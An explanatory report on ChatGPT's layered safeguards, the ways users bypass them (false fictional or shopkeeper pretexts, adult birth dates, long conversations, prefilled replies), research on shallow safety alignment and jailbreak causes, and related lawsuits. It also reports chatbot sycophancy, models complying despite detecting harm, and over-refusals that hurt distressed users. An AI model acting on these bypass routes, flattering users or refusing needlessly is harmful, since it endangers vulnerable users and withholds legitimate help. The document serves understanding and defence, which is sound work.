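# How chatbot safeguards against harmful content are bypassed, and what lawsuits say about their adequacy

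## What chatbot safeguards are and what counts as bypassing them

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Companies train and configure these systems to refuse some requests, such as for instructions on making a weapon, and to steer people who seem to be in danger towards help. A safeguard is any measure that serves either purpose.

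A chatbot that refuses a question can sometimes be led to answer it by rewording the question or asking a long run of follow-ups. Many people are exposed to such failures. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, cites OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. It also cites the institute's own finding that two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have used a chatbot. Private plaintiffs and state governments have sued OpenAI over harms that they trace to its products, and part of the dispute is whether the safeguards were good enough. To follow that dispute, readers need to know what the safeguards are, because the term covers several quite different things used together.

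### The layers a message passes through

Suppose a sixteen-year-old has spent several evenings telling ChatGPT about feeling hopeless, and now asks about self-harm. OpenAI has publicly described much of what can happen next. Other companies' safeguards may work differently, and the order here is for ease of reading and doesn't necessarily reflect how the system is built.

An account's age category affects its safeguards even before anyone types a message. The teenager gave a date of birth at sign-up, but OpenAI also uses a model to estimate whether an account probably belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on the account's age, the times of day it is used, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT tightens its limits on graphic violence, romantic role play,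 depictions of self-harm and some other material. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer settings when it isn't confident about someone's age.

OpenAI also sets written rules for model behaviour, which it publishes in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nothing in a conversation can override them. Next come system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, then instructions from developers who build on the models, then those from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. The rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, so under the Model Spec a user cannot cancel it by saying that the rules no longer apply. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Some instructions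 reach the model as system messages, text that OpenAI inserts into the conversation and that users typically never see. The model has to learn the rest through training. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) likewise presents the principles added for users under 18 as intended rather than measured behaviour.

Once the message arrives, a classifier may score it for risk. A classifier is a model separate from the one that writes the reply. It can score single messages or whole conversations, and its score can trigger a block, a switch to a different model or an alert. Someone must choose the score at which it acts. A high threshold lets more dangerous messages through, while a low one obstructs legitimate work by people such as nurses and crime writers. On a help page about blocked prompts, OpenAI tells users that it may stop a message that looks like an attempt to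 circumvent its content policies. Besides classifiers, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other automated tools, including blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, a technique for recognising copies of known files.

A system can respond to a worrying score without blocking the conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon transfer some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before answering, whichever model the user had picked. It said reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently in its own tests and are more resistant to adversarial prompts. A later post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, reports that OpenAI had begun re-routing sensitive conversations to safer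 models.

Whichever model receives the message, its training should lead it to answer a harmful request with a refusal, a reply that declines all or part of the request. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method it calls safe completions, under which the model may decline only part of a request by giving a general answer and leaving out the detail that could be unsafe.

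The teenager's earlier chats also matter, but a chatbot can't take them into account in a new chat unless something carries the history across. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a dedicated model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

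If the model produces something it should have withheld, a classifier that checks the output can still block the reply. OpenAI applies stronger protections here for minors and people who have not logged in. It has acknowledged that some content got past this check, usually because the classifier rated the severity too low. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an online directory of helplines elsewhere.

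The remaining layer consists of people. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that if a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, trained reviewers assess a serious self-harm concern before any alert goes out. The alert gives the type of concern but no transcript. OpenAI warns parents that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss things. Adults can nominate someone to receive a similar notice, and OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). In a separate process for threats to other people, reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

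### What "the safeguard failed" can mean

Because the layers do different jobs, saying that a safeguard failed could mean at least three things. The model may have supplied content it should have withheld. It may have withheld the content but offered no help to somebody who plainly needed it. Or the system may have detected signs of danger, but nothing happened because no reviewer looked or no alert went out.

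A refusal can itself be a failure. If a user confesses to suicidal thoughts, a chatbot that expresses discomfort and changes the subject violates OpenAI's Model Spec, even though its reply contains nothing harmful. A bare "can't help" to a user who says he wants to shoot someone is a lesser fault, because OpenAI prefers a reply that engages with the anger and suggests support. A test that checks only whether the model gave out dangerous information would pass both replies.

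The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, the chatbot still refused explicit sexual role play, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers judged warranted across the mental health conditions they tried. Parental alerts did even worse. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alert to the parent. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive history.

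The testers infer that alerts depend on accumulated history more than on the severity of what a teenager writes. That is plausible, but from outside nobody can tell a detector that never fired from a reviewer who looked and decided against an alert. For the parent the outcome is the same. For an engineer, or a court asking what the company should have done differently, those are two separate faults. (The institute takes some of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products that it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence.)

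### What counts as a bypass

A bypass occurs when a user asks for or steers a chatbot towards content that a safeguard was meant to block, on purpose or not, and the chatbot produces it. Calling something a bypass does not settle who is to blame, and people often use the word too broadly.

An expert's deliberate attack on a chatbot's safeguards is often called a jailbreak. An attack may fail, but if it succeeds, it produces a bypass. A person with no technical knowledge can also bypass a safeguard by rephrasing a question. Treating "attack" and "bypass" as synonyms wrongly implies that anyone who got past a safeguard must have been trying hard to do so.

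A safeguard can also fail without anyone bypassing it, as when a model gives dangerous advice unprompted in an ordinary chat, or omits the crisis line after a user plainly states an intent to self-harm.

The third is a gap, where the user bypasses nothing because no safeguard existed. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. The company said its first protections had focused on acute self-harm, and that ChatGPT might not recognise this as dangerous and could subtly reinforce the belief.

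The opposite error is over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request that was safe to answer. OpenAI's rules count this as a violation too. For instance, the model should explain what legal insider trading is, not refuse because of the phrase. A company could end every bypass by making its chatbot refuse everything, but that would also block legitimate requests, so figures for bypasses mean little without some idea of how many harmless questions the same system refuses.

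The definition looks tidy in the abstract, and four ordinary users put some strain on it.

A novelist might ask a chatbot for a realistic crime scene. Nothing in the request signals harm, and when intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and comply. The model should not ask about the user's purpose to decide whether to refuse. But the rule against giving detailed, actionable steps for hurting people applies whatever the user's reason, except when the model is reworking text the user supplied. The model should therefore write the scene, with its mood and consequences, but leave out any usable procedure. Including such a procedure would be a bypass, even though the novelist is blameless and may not notice it, and refusing to write the scene at all would be an over-refusal.

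The novelist's case is manageable because the rule applies to the content. Other rules depend on what the user appears to want, which makes a bypass harder to define. OpenAI gives the example of shoplifting. The model should refuse to give tips on getting away with it but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, and a thief can pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI admits that this is "not ideal" and classes it as human misuse, not AI misbehaviour, so by that view the model worked as intended. This report still counts it as a bypass, because the thief lied to get an answer that a truthful request would not have produced. A reader could not detect the bypass from the transcript, which would be identical to an honest shopkeeper's.

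A person at risk may say that a question is for a story, in exactly the words a novelist would use, so the model has to judge the request by its context. The Model Spec calls for a supportive, safety-first response whenever context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user never states an intention. In OpenAI's example, someone mentions a lost job and unpaid rent and then asks where to buy an everyday item, and a reply that only names a shop is a violation. By the same reasoning, a claim to be writing fiction should not lead the model to disregard earlier signs of distress. If the model accepts the claim and supplies the detail, the person has bypassed the safeguard, and the system has probably also failed to offer help. If there were no earlier signs, the model can't distinguish the person from a novelist, and the only protection left is the rule that withholds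 the dangerous detail from everybody. Obtaining the detail counts as a bypass whether or not the person lied deliberately, though a deliberate lie may well affect the legal argument, since OpenAI says its usage policies may prohibit attempts to circumvent its safeguards.

A teenager can bypass the teenage settings by registering with an adult's date of birth, then get answers those settings would have withheld by asking plain questions. This bypasses only the age layer, because the rules that protect adults still apply. Age prediction is meant to catch this, but OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* calls it an extra safety check that "is not perfect". When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested it repeatedly over many days, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot's replies acknowledged it. Test accounts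 may give the predictor less data than a real teenager's months of use. Still, a stated age of 13 is a very strong signal, and the result is hard to reconcile with the company's promise to default to the safer settings when in doubt.

The last user keeps talking, without telling a false story or giving a false birthday. OpenAI has said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but "after many messages over a long period of time" give an answer that breaks its own rules. This is very similar to the failure that nobody provoked, but it counts as a bypass because the user asked for something that the system would have withheld earlier in the conversation. If the model had offered the same content unasked, it would have been a malfunction. The definition includes the words "on purpose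 or not" mainly for this user, who may not know there was a safeguard to get past.

### Allegations and findings

Much of what the public knows about particular failures comes from complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits. In a complaint, the plaintiff describes what happened, names the laws that the defendant allegedly broke, and asks for money or a court order. The plaintiff chooses what to quote and what to leave out, and no judge checks the facts before filing. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count thirteen complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general, whose main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also allege, in support, that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, which no court has yet found to be true. OpenAI says in its April 2026 post that it keeps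 refining its safeguards and works hard to enforce its policies, claims that are also untested in court.

The defendant can answer the allegations one by one, or first file a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end the case early. To rule on the motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. California's state courts, which have grouped many of the ChatGPT cases in a coordinated proceeding known as JCCP 5431, use a similar device called a demurrer. If the judge denies the motion, the claims go forward and the two sides can demand documents and sworn testimony from each other. If the judge grants it, the claims fail as pleaded, though the plaintiff often gets permission to revise them. Neither ruling establishes whether the chatbot did what the complaint describes. A judge or jury decides that only after weighing evidence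 from both sides, and many cases settle before then, usually without a finding.

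## Why rewording a request can change a refusal into an answer

A chatbot can handle a request safely and then fail on the same request in slightly different words. To measure how often this happens, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 language models on 115 ambiguous requests, each of which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Each request was written in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, a model gave safe replies to all five wordings for 53% of the requests and unsafe replies to all five for 21%. For the remaining quarter, the safety of the replies depended on the wording.

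Those percentages are rough. Another language model graded the replies, and in a check on ambiguous requests, its harm scores differed from those of human raters by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers ran most of the models at a default setting that makes word choice partly random, so chance may explain some of the changes. The requests covered weapons, hacking, fraud and similar subjects, but not self-harm. Even if the true share were half as large, the effect of phrasing would still need explaining, and most explanations start with how models learn to refuse.

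### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the reply so far, and the system picks one. General training on text produces a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but has not been specifically trained to refuse requests.

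Models usually learn to refuse in two further stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests paired with the replies they want, and adjust its internal settings to make those replies more probable. In the second, people or other models judge which of several replies is better, and developers make the preferred kind more probable. Some do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a separate model to predict the judgments and use its scores as a reward. Others use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

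OpenAI adds a written policy to the first stage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model receives a request with the safety policy for that subject, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the policy so that the model learns to apply it without seeing it.

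Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't add a fixed rule like one a programmer would write. The effect is most reliable for requests that resemble the training examples. Whether the model refuses an unfamiliar wording depends on how well the training generalizes. The model also keeps whatever it learned about dangerous subjects before safety training, so it can still reveal that information when its tendency to refuse is weak.

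### Competing aims and uneven coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still use as a starting point, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but a request can be worded so that refusing would conflict with the training to follow instructions, which may then outweigh the safety training. Creating such a conflict doesn't take technical skill. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request presented as an innocent educational question.

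The other proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. General training covers a very wide range of languages, styles and formats, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. A model can therefore understand and answer some kinds of request that it has not been trained to refuse.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues used them to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 that the researchers had drawn from the companies' own safety tests. When the researchers neutralized or reversed the wording meant to create a conflict between aims, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which is decent evidence that this wording had caused them. But the researchers counted any on-topic reply as a success without checking whether it was accurate,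 and the companies have long since replaced those models. The results also don't prove that ordinary rewordings work for the same reason as attacks that experts designed from a theory.

The more lasting part of the paper may be its argument that bigger models would not solve the problem. Competition between aims comes from what developers train the model to do, so making the model bigger doesn't remove it. Uneven coverage could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of request that safety training has to cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence of uneven coverage from tests that combined several known manipulations. Uppaal and colleagues' results also seem to fit. Models were safest across different versions of a task when it asked for a plan or procedure, and did considerably worse with explanations and troubleshooting,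 where the danger is less obvious from the form of the question.

Still, the 2025 taxonomy calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are "insufficiently understood". One gap is that neither cause explains what safety training changes inside a reply.

### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They compared the base and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token of an answer, they measured how much the two versions differed in what they would write next.

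Their measure is the per-token Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P(v) be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v at a certain position, and Q(v) the probability that the base model gives to it, with the request and the preceding tokens the same for both. The divergence at that position is

D = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they move apart.

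In an invented example with only two possible continuations at each point, the base model starts its reply with a refusal with a probability of 10%, and the trained model does so with a probability of 90%. The divergence between the two models is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. When both models are already some way into a harmful answer, the base model continues it with a probability of 90% and the trained model with 85%. The divergence is then only about 0.01, because safety training has changed almost nothing at that point.

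The real models showed this shape, with high divergence over the first few tokens and much lower divergence afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. A model with shallow alignment can still look safe in a test because the probability of a whole harmful answer equals the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability close to zero, the product is close to zero even when the second probability is close to one.

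Two experiments showed that the opening of a reply strongly affects whether the rest is harmful. When the researchers started the base models' replies with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. The safety-trained Llama gave no harmful replies to the plain requests, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57%.

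ChatGPT users can't normally write the start of the chatbot's reply, so these figures don't measure the effect of rewording. But they suggest how a small change in a request could have a large effect. If the new wording makes the chatbot slightly less likely to open with a refusal, and the reply happens to start some other way, the safety training does little to stop the rest of it.

The researchers trace the problem to the training examples. The people who write example replies don't start giving harmful instructions and then stop to refuse, so the model has no examples of this to learn from. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores replies the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a partial harmful answer that could be penalized.

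The proposed repair is to train the model on the missing cases, called safety recovery examples, in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. The researchers gave the safety-trained Llama further training on 256 sets of this material. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its general usefulness. Afterwards, the share of harmful replies fell from 42% to 3% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57% to 4.5% when forty were. On a standard comparison of general helpfulness, the model's win rate slipped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair was weaker against an attack that works through the wording of the request, whose success rate fell from 37% to 18%. This attack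 is closer to ordinary rewording, and the remaining 18% suggests that shallow training is only part of the explanation.

### What later research adds

Several later papers explain why training concentrates on the opening of a response. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), an early token influences the prediction of every token after it, so corrections from many positions add up in the parts of the model that govern early tokens. The parts that govern later tokens receive weaker corrections.

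Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a different reason. Once a reply has started as a refusal, even the base model can continue it with confidence, so there is little left to learn from the later words. They prove a version of this under an idealised assumption. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, then training can shift the probabilities at that position by at most a constant times the square root of 2ε, which approaches zero as the model becomes more certain. In real models they found probabilities nearer 0.5 than 1 after the first few words, so the proof exaggerates the tendency. Both accounts predict a high divergence at the start, so Qi's measurements alone are not enough to choose between them.

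Lyu and colleagues also argue that extending refusals deeper into the reply is not enough. Because a model tends to continue in the same direction, a harmful passage can keep going wherever it begins, even after a long and proper refusal. In their view, a model has to learn to break off at any point in the reply.

Shallowness seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, summed over the reply, training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimisation in three models. The advantage held between tokens 20 and 100, well past the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the request before it commits to a reply. The divergence then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades once the reply is under way. Most of the change still comes early, but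 it now affects a judgement about the request rather than just a stock apology.

*EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, concludes that the findings are consistent with safety training being only a surface layer in selected models and settings, but do not establish that training after the base stage affects only style.

Models may detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of three small open models and found one pattern associated with whether a request was harmful and another associated with whether the model would refuse. When they strengthened the harmfulness pattern on an innocent request, the models tended to say that it could cause harm. Strengthening the refusal pattern made the models refuse without reversing their judgement of whether the request was harmful.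 Some attacks weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern largely intact.

The same gap appears later, as the model generates its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although the researchers had to insert special formatting markers to read it well. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that many poorly aligned reasoning models kept a strong signal to refuse while reasoning but lost it just before the answer began, which a lack of information about the danger would not explain.

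Uppaal and colleagues tested the distinction using only the models' replies. For each ambiguous request that had drawn an unsafe reply, they showed the model the request again and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they counted the original error as a failure to detect the risk; otherwise, they counted it as a failure to act on the risk. Both kinds of failure were common, but their proportions varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tended towards failures to act. The test probably overstates how often models detect danger in ordinary use, because asking how cautious to be hints that caution may be needed. Even so, the results make it unlikely that one explanation covers all rewording failures.

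### Why a stated purpose is hard to judge

Better training would not remove every difficulty, because some requests, like the one that a novelist and a person at risk might both send, don't contain the information needed to judge them. Adding a purpose helps only if people with that purpose are more likely to write those words than people without it, and anyone can type that a question is for a novel. (A claimed fictional purpose is also at issue in *Raine*, one of the lawsuits against OpenAI.)

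A clinician faced with a worrying request would ask questions about it. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed mental health professionals about refusals that chatbot users had reported. One said that if someone requested an illegal drug, she would want to know what the person hoped to get from it. Another described the usual way of assessing suicide risk, in which each answer about intent, planning and access to means raises or lowers the level of concern. A chatbot can ask such questions too, but its only evidence is what the person types in reply.

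Refusal training handles this ambiguity poorly because it teaches the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model trained this way, two requests for the same technical information about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, which was slightly blunter, although the information would have been equally useful or dangerous in either case.

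To address this, OpenAI introduced the safe-completion method with GPT-5, which focuses on what the reply contains. During reinforcement learning, one model scores a reply for safety, s, and another scores it for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is h × s, so a seriously unsafe reply gets nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it isn't very helpful. The model can still get a good reward by offering a safe alternative.

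OpenAI tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. A second comparison is more informative because its two models differed only in safety training, while GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged 90% of replies safe with the new method and 87% with the old. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old model's in 30%, so the gain in helpfulness was clearer than the gain in safety. OpenAI was testing its own method, and self-harm is not among the four subject categories it reports separately.

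Judging the output is also difficult, because a general answer without any steps can still reveal the mechanism or weak point that someone needs to cause harm. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and found that 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe only 19% of the time.

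### Where to set the threshold

If nobody can tell from the words alone who is at risk, a company has to decide how many at-risk messages it will accept missing and how many others it will accept wrongly flagging. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages on a sensitive subject, 10,000 of them from people at risk. The company can choose between two settings for its classifier. The strict setting catches 90% of the at-risk messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others, while the permissive setting catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%.

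| | Strict setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk messages caught | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| At-risk messages missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| False alarms | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| All messages flagged | 58,500 | 16,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 41% |

The 5% error rate applies to 990,000 harmless messages, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than five to one. This happens with any rare danger, even when the detector is fairly good.

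The strict setting catches 2,000 more messages from people at risk, but it also raises 39,600 more false alarms, or about 20 for each additional at-risk message. Anyone who thinks missing a person in danger is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer it. That view is easy to defend if a flag only adds a helpline number to an otherwise normal reply, since an unneeded number wastes a few seconds of the reader's time and a death can't be undone.

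The argument for the permissive setting gets stronger as the response to a flag becomes more intrusive. If each flag blocks the reply, the strict setting blocks replies to 49,500 messages from people such as nurses, students, novelists and worried relatives. If each flag sends the conversation to human reviewers, they have to read 58,500 conversations, most of them harmless, and may well become slower or less attentive with the harmful ones. A company could use different thresholds for different responses, adding a helpline at a low score and requiring a much higher score before refusing or alerting a parent.

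The benefit of catching an at-risk message, which both arguments assume, depends on what the chatbot does next. A refusal can itself cause harm. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, and interviewed 16 of them at length. When one user remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He said he no longer felt supported and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user said she felt ashamed when told she had raised something inappropriate. A professional worried that someone already feeling hopeless would take a refusal as a sign that even the AI did not want to help.

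Referrals to other help didn't always repair the damage. Some users found them dismissive, and one avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared losing her privacy and having the police visit. Another, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right.

The ratings were less negative than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the refusals they were shown at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Taken together, the two groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the short-term ones. The examples came from news reports and online discussions, where people mostly describe bad experiences, and only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused while seeking support. The study shows that refusals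 can hurt people in distress, but not how often they do or how the same people would have fared with an answer.

There is a case for improving refusals as well as reducing them. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested instructions that told models to decline supportively and suggest suitable help. On 500 prompts, ratings of the refusals improved by 28% over a generic baseline. After further training on such replies, models almost always refused and referred users to help, but their replies became less relevant to what the user had said. The benefit also carried over poorly to other subjects, so coverage is uneven for supportive replies too.

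Context can improve the choice between the two settings. Suppose the classifier considers only messages from people who have shown earlier signs of distress, and one in ten of those messages comes from someone at risk instead of one in a hundred. With the same error rates, two-thirds of the strict setting's flags would be right. But the company would have to keep and use sensitive information about earlier conversations, which some users will not want. Several of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred that the chatbot ask what they meant before refusing. A question is little trouble for an honest user and may give a person at risk an opening to say more, though someone determined to get an answer can lie again.

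## Why safeguards can weaken over follow-ups and long conversations

A chatbot that asks what a user means before refusing makes the conversation longer, and safeguards may work less well in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. It was describing only its own products, and it did not say how long a conversation has to be before safeguards weaken, how often this happens or which parts of the training are affected.

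In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 it reported better results on long chats in its own tests, but still called recognising risk that emerges slowly "a difficult, long-term challenge". The August post did not explain why safety training would degrade. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which depend on what the model reads before it writes each reply.

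### What the model reads at each turn

Each time a user sends a message, the system gives the language model the text of the conversation so far, because the model has no running memory of it. This text includes any instructions from the company, the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used the same arrangement in its tests.

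If a chat begins with 500 words of instructions and each exchange adds 300 words, the instructions make up 63% of the text after one exchange and 3% after fifty. By then, the model's replies can also be influenced by far more other text, much of it about what the user wants. The instructions' share of influence isn't necessarily 3%, though, because a model doesn't weigh text by counting words.

A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. When a chat exceeds that limit, the system may replace older messages with a summary. In *The locked chat*, EshAlora (2026) describes playing out a thriller with Claude over more than six thousand messages, during which the app summarized the chat at least six times. After one of these summaries, the model could not recall events from a few scenes earlier. An early mention of suicidal thoughts could be lost in the same way, though one user's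 account can't show how often that happens.

### Early instructions in a growing text

The best evidence that instructions lose their hold comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, into psychotherapy and synthetic transcripts at depths of up to 200 speaker turns. Then 49 models and eight clinicians had to say which statements expressed such thoughts. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged statements that really were suicidal) and recall R (the share of suicidal statements that got flagged):

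F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The models' scores fell as conversations got longer in every model family, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. The researchers then tested the 12 best models on transcripts of up to 1,500 turns and tried repeating the instructions. In therapy transcripts, this recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance, which strongly suggests that the original instructions had lost influence. In one type of adversarial transcript it recovered only 38%, so that loss of influence doesn't explain the whole decline, and the content of the conversation mattered as well as its length.

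This was a classification task, and a model that spots a suicidal statement may still reply badly to it. Despite the decline, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

Some of the weakness also appears in tasks unrelated to safety. Philippe Laban and his team tested models on tasks such as coding and maths, giving them the information either in one message or spread over several. Spreading it out reduced performance by 39% in their original study and by 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

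### How compliance and agreement build up

A model's earlier replies are part of its input, so a concession at turn 10 may influence turn 11. Lyu and colleagues found that within a single reply, a harmful passage tends to continue once it has begun, and the same tendency could operate from one reply to the next. *When support becomes dependence* came close to testing this directly by comparing ordinary conversations, in which the model could see its earlier replies, with versions that kept only the user's messages. The differences were modest at first and larger at later turns, but the user's messages also became riskier over time, so the study could not isolate the effect of the model's earlier replies. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences grew significantly on only one of the three measures, how well the replies preserved the user's human support.

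*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a larger audit, also found that concerning behaviour increased over the conversation. It scored each exchange separately so that earlier replies would not affect the scores of later ones. The increase was steeper with simulated users who had mania or psychosis than with those who had depression. It was also earlier and sharper when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or have their experiences glorified. The chatbot's earlier compliance could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency to give users what they ask for.

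Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when that is unwarranted. Training on human preferences encourages it, because people often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after complaints that it flattered users and endorsed problematic ideas, and in October 2026 it adjusted GPT-6 to reduce flattery, according to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*.

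Over a conversation, a chatbot's agreement can make a user more confident, which can lead to more agreement. Suppose a user thinks a strange belief has a 10% chance of being true and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true belief as with a false one. By Bayes' rule, each agreement doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9. After five agreements they are 32 to 9, a probability of 78%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, the user has learned nothing from those replies but has become much more confident, and will probably show that confidence in the next message.

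*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a fuller mathematical model of such spirals and varies the degree of sycophancy to show its causal role. The user in the model reasons ideally, which makes it harder to blame spirals on gullible users, but a model can't show how common spirals are.

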